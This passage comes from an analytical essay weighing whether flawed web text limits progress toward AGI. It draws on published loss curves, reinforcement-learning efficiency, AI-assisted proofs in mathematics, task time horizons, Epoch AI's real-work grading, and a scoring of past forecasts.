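LeCun also objects to producing answers one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing a fatal error, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. This objection would apply to a model trained on any text.

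The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Reinforcement learning weakens the second assumption because it rewards answers in which the model makes an error and then corrects it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Contrary to the formula, longer answers from such a model can be more accurate than short ones.

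### Why developers start with text

The usual reply to Sutton is that pretraining makes learning from experience practical. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games. It could start from random moves because every game it played against itself had a winner. A language model that started from random tokens would almost never produce a success to learn from. If it had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and only one 50-token program passed a test, it would succeed about once in 10²⁵⁰ attempts, while a pretrained model might succeed once in ten.

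Learning from success and failure is slow compared with pretraining, which gives the model something to learn from at every token. Each attempt provides at most one bit of information, and it provides that much only when the chance of success is 50%. At 25% it provides 0.81 bits, and at one in a million only about 0.00002. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may write more than a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take a person an hour or two, so it gets less than one bit per million tokens.

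Karpathy made a similar point in his interview with Patel, when he called pretraining a "crappy evolution". Animals start life with abilities that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and pretraining on text is an easier way to give a model a starting point. LeCun's best-known comparison partly supports this view. In 2016 he compared learning without labels or rewards to the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top, though he would now choose different methods.

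If this reply is right, premise 4 overstates what pretraining on web text has to achieve. The model only has to be right often enough for a check to find some successes to reinforce, even if it is usually wrong. Errors and trivia in the text make those successes rarer and training more expensive, but they don't cap the model's ability on subjects where a reliable check exists. On other subjects, the model remains much more dependent on what people wrote.

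Sutton was not persuaded when Patel suggested this. He expects systems built on human knowledge to eventually lose to systems that learn from experience from the start, as has happened before in AI. Some evidence suggests that the starting point can limit a model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 16 answers from the trained model had only 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model, so training had made the model explore less.

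It is also uncertain how far developers can scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance kept improving as the company increased reinforcement learning compute about tenfold. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that fitted curves reliably predict results in mathematics only up to about twice the compute used to fit them, and are less accurate in programming and planning. Forecasts of the gains from a hundred times more reinforcement learning are much less reliable than forecasts of pretraining loss.

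## Measured progress and the record of forecasts

If poor text were stopping base models from improving, their pretraining loss should have levelled off as companies spent more on training. Outsiders could not check this until November 2026 because the leading laboratories kept their losses secret. On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 as part of his case for capping pretraining loss. Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days later.

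### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists approximate losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The third column shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigned to the actual next token, calculated as e^(−loss).

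| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-open mathematical problems |

Small differences in loss per token add up over a passage. The loss fell by 0.15 per token between GPT-4 and the newest model, or by 15 over 100 tokens (about ten lines of code). The newer model therefore gives the actual code a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times higher.

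Most of that improvement came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. On their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is less certain than the bend itself. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The range is wide partly because the earlier slope is so close to zero. If the later slope stayed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four, and an earlier slope of 0.016 would give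 about ten.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka considers the curve the first good evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining has not reached a plateau. But in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), he would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better text or methods.

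The curve is still some evidence against premise 2. Professional code is written carefully, so a model pulled towards the average web page by errors and trivia should be bad at predicting it, but OpenAI's models kept getting better at it. OpenAI may have trained them on more code, though, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to code.

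### Why the curve may have bent

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses do not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. Two models that predict the whole file equally well, with a total loss of 910, would have losses of 0.91 and 0.96 per token. An uncorrected change like this would make progress in the flat years after GPT-4 look smaller than it was. It could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

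The test sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses but would not by itself create a bend in the curve. A change in training that happened to suit this kind of code could.

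A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for another one. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

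If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in late 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about a quarter of the rate since February.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at one company would produce that difference. The two companies used different test texts, so the levels of their loss curves aren't comparable.

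Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, have no bend in early 2026. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They think models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI could have raised its scores that way between GPT-4o and o3, when its loss barely moved, and then relied more on pretraining in 2026. Alternatively, a lower loss on code may add less to general capability than Pachocki believes.

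### How far the loss could still fall

Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the rate of progress since February, or in around three years at the earlier rate.

Nobody knows the floor on loss for this sample of code, which is the constant E in the scaling law. The models since GPT-4 would have closed 58% of the distance to the floor if it were 0.65, but only 25% if it were 0.30. According to KIberblick's report, small improvements in loss close to the floor could correspond to large jumps in ability.

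Later models went well below a loss of about 0.9 on the same code, although that loss might have looked like a floor between 2023 and 2025. The unpredictability of the code therefore did not stop earlier models from going lower. Poor training text might have stopped them, if OpenAI improved its text in the meantime. In that case, the company could repair the fault, which is not what premise 2 requires.

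### Progress with less compute than outsiders assumed

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan, who disclosed this along with the loss curve, says public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

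These runs used at most a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues gave for the largest current runs, and at most a ten-thousandth of the 10³⁰ FLOP at which they expect raw web text to overtake filtered text. At this scale, developers should still benefit from choosing their text carefully. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for much of the progress usually credited to algorithms, some of the gains Kaplan describes may have come from better text.

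At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need roughly 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the 400 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues consider usable. Developers could use the same compute to train a smaller model on far more text, so "peak data" may still matter to companies that want models that are cheap to run.

Kaplan's account makes the record harder for either side in the scaling dispute to use as evidence. Someone who said in 2023 that more compute alone would not be enough can point out that companies did not rely on compute alone. A defender of current methods can reply that the improvements kept the same basic approach of pretraining followed by post-training.

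### New mathematics

The strongest results so far come from mathematics. An early one concerns a question about points on a plane: if there are n of them, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? OpenAI explains that n points in a line give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. The best construction anyone knew, based on a rescaled grid, gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

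Mathematicians found the method less surprising than the result, because the tools already existed and the approach was straightforward in hindsight. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that people made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. She thinks the experts who checked the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, thinks the model was lucky to find one of the uncommon cases where experts had tried and missed something.

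This bears directly on premise 3. The prevailing opinion was wrong, and a model that only repeated it would have been unlikely to look for a counterexample, but the literature contained the tools for finding one. The model's result therefore went beyond what any author had concluded, though an expert could perhaps have reached it from the same papers.

Luck becomes a less convincing explanation as the results accumulate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central question in group theory. It also disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be identified from algebras built from them. Other results include exponentially better limits on the size of error-correcting codes and new findings on how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent.

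On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the release, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that outside checks had confirmed it too.

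A proof that passes such a check is correct whatever the model read in training. Mathematics is therefore a very good test of whether a model trained on web text can discover something new, but a poor test of whether it can tell truth from error when nothing checks its work. The Riemann proof also does not settle how autonomously the model can work, because Alpöge guided the approach, although he has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anyone who defines AGI by its breadth would also want results on tasks unlike mathematics.

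### Longer tasks, and work that no program can grade

Software is the best-measured example outside mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

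A 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, and a model that can finish one is clearly doing more than continuing familiar text. But a 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs, and most office work has no pass-or-fail test.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The best result was on an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

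Most of the weaknesses were in judgement. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If developers use such a model as a grader where no automatic check exists, it could reward the faults that training is supposed to remove.

Epoch AI's test is evidence against calling these models AGI under any definition that requires them to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. It is much weaker evidence about the cause. The training data may include little text that shows how a researcher decides what matters. Von Werra describes this kind of gap, and a cleaner selection of web pages would not fill it. Reinforcement learning that rewards final answers could also be at fault. A single employer set both the tasks and the standard,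 so a test at a hospital or a law firm might produce quite different results.

In other tests, models also seem to do worse on whole jobs than on parts of jobs. KIberblick describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that places coding agents in a simulated company. The best agents passed nearly two thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of the 101 tasks. If each task had six independent tests and an agent passed each one 65% of the time, it would pass all six about 8% of the time. The low number of solved tasks may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes spread over many tasks, much as with the consistency scores in Humanity's First Exam.

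Progress has also been less dramatic under tighter conditions. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that progress on three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setting. That would fit the evidence that post-training most improves the skills developers train for.

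### A forecast about scaling alone

In June 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in "AI scaling myths" that they saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They described AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable job as effectively as any human.

Their first reason was that scaling laws predict loss, but users care about new abilities, and no law predicts when those will appear. If models can do only the tasks represented in their training text, adding more will stop helping once the text covers every task people write about.

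Narayanan and Kapoor also thought developers were close to the limit of good text. YouTube, for example, has about 150 billion minutes of video. Nonstop speech at 150 words a minute would come to about 30 trillion tokens, but they pointed out that much of the video is music, still images or video games. They put the usable amount well below the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, even before filtering.

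This argument is mostly about the quantity of text and the limits of generalization. They discuss quality largely as a remedy, noting that careful cleaning lets developers build equally good models from much smaller datasets. They therefore reach the same conclusion as the argument from data quality without relying on its premise that poor text does permanent damage.

Their main forecast is hard to score because companies never tried scaling alone. They added large amounts of reinforcement learning, so even if a system that everyone accepts as AGI appeared tomorrow, it would not contradict the forecast. Several of the supporting claims are easier to judge:

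- **No law predicts new abilities.** This has held up well. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear below a loss of 0.70, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which would appear at the levels OpenAI has already reached.
- **Developers do not use synthetic data to add volume.** This is now wrong. Synthetic text makes up almost a third of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC.
- **Scaling may already be finished.** Narayanan and Kapoor offered this as one possibility, alongside another factor of a hundred or so. OpenAI's flat losses until late 2025 seemed to support it, and the fall in 2026 counts against it, although nobody outside the company knows how much compute that fall took.
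- **Models may be unable to do much that is absent from their training text.** They leaned towards this view but called the evidence incomplete. The new proofs are strong evidence against it in mathematics.

They also expected training by self-play, which had worked so well for Go, to succeed in only a few areas, and named writing code as one candidate. This was a good guess, since programming and mathematics have improved fastest, with the help of automatic checks.

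### A survey of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a similar question for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Defenders and critics of current methods often cite this figure as a forecast, even though it has no date attached. Respondents also did not have to say what they thought was missing. Some may have had poor web text in mind, while others might have wanted a body, a memory or explicit logical rules, and the percentage groups them all together. It is evidence that many researchers doubted the whole method, but it provides almost no evidence of their reasons.

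The phrase "current approaches" will also become harder to interpret. The first reasoning models were already on sale by early 2025, so a respondent could have counted reinforcement learning as part of the current approach or as something new. If AGI arrives through present methods plus some way for models to keep learning after release, the 76% majority and their opponents will both be able to claim they were right. For now, only an undisputed AGI built by scaling the methods of 2025 would show that the majority was wrong.

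### Karpathy's decade

In the October 2025 interview in which he called pretraining data "total garbage", Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about ten years away, or around 2035. He was talking about agents that a company could employ like a worker or an intern. He said the agents of the time were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but hard, and he based the ten-year figure on his own sense of how long such things take.

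The quality of web text was not the main reason for the delay. In his view, poor text makes progress slower and more expensive but does not prevent AGI.

Nobody can score the prediction before the mid-2030s, but some evidence since it was made suggests that progress may be faster than forecast. If the time horizon that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, by late 2028. That extrapolation covers software tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate, and such trends can stop without warning. The faults that Epoch AI found are closer to what Karpathy had in mind, because an intern who rarely looks beyond a first attempt needs a lot of supervision, and one who does not learn from correction keeps needing it.

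### Which way forecasters have missed

Shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored predictions made over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

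Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July, by Todd's count. Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also far too low. He predicted that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

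These errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who was confident that progress would soon stall. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because revenue depends on what customers find useful and FrontierMath questions have answers that a program can check. A sceptic could have underestimated both and still be right that the same methods will not produce a competent researcher. Company leaders were the only group in Todd's review that expected too much, and they are also the people who most often say that AGI is close.
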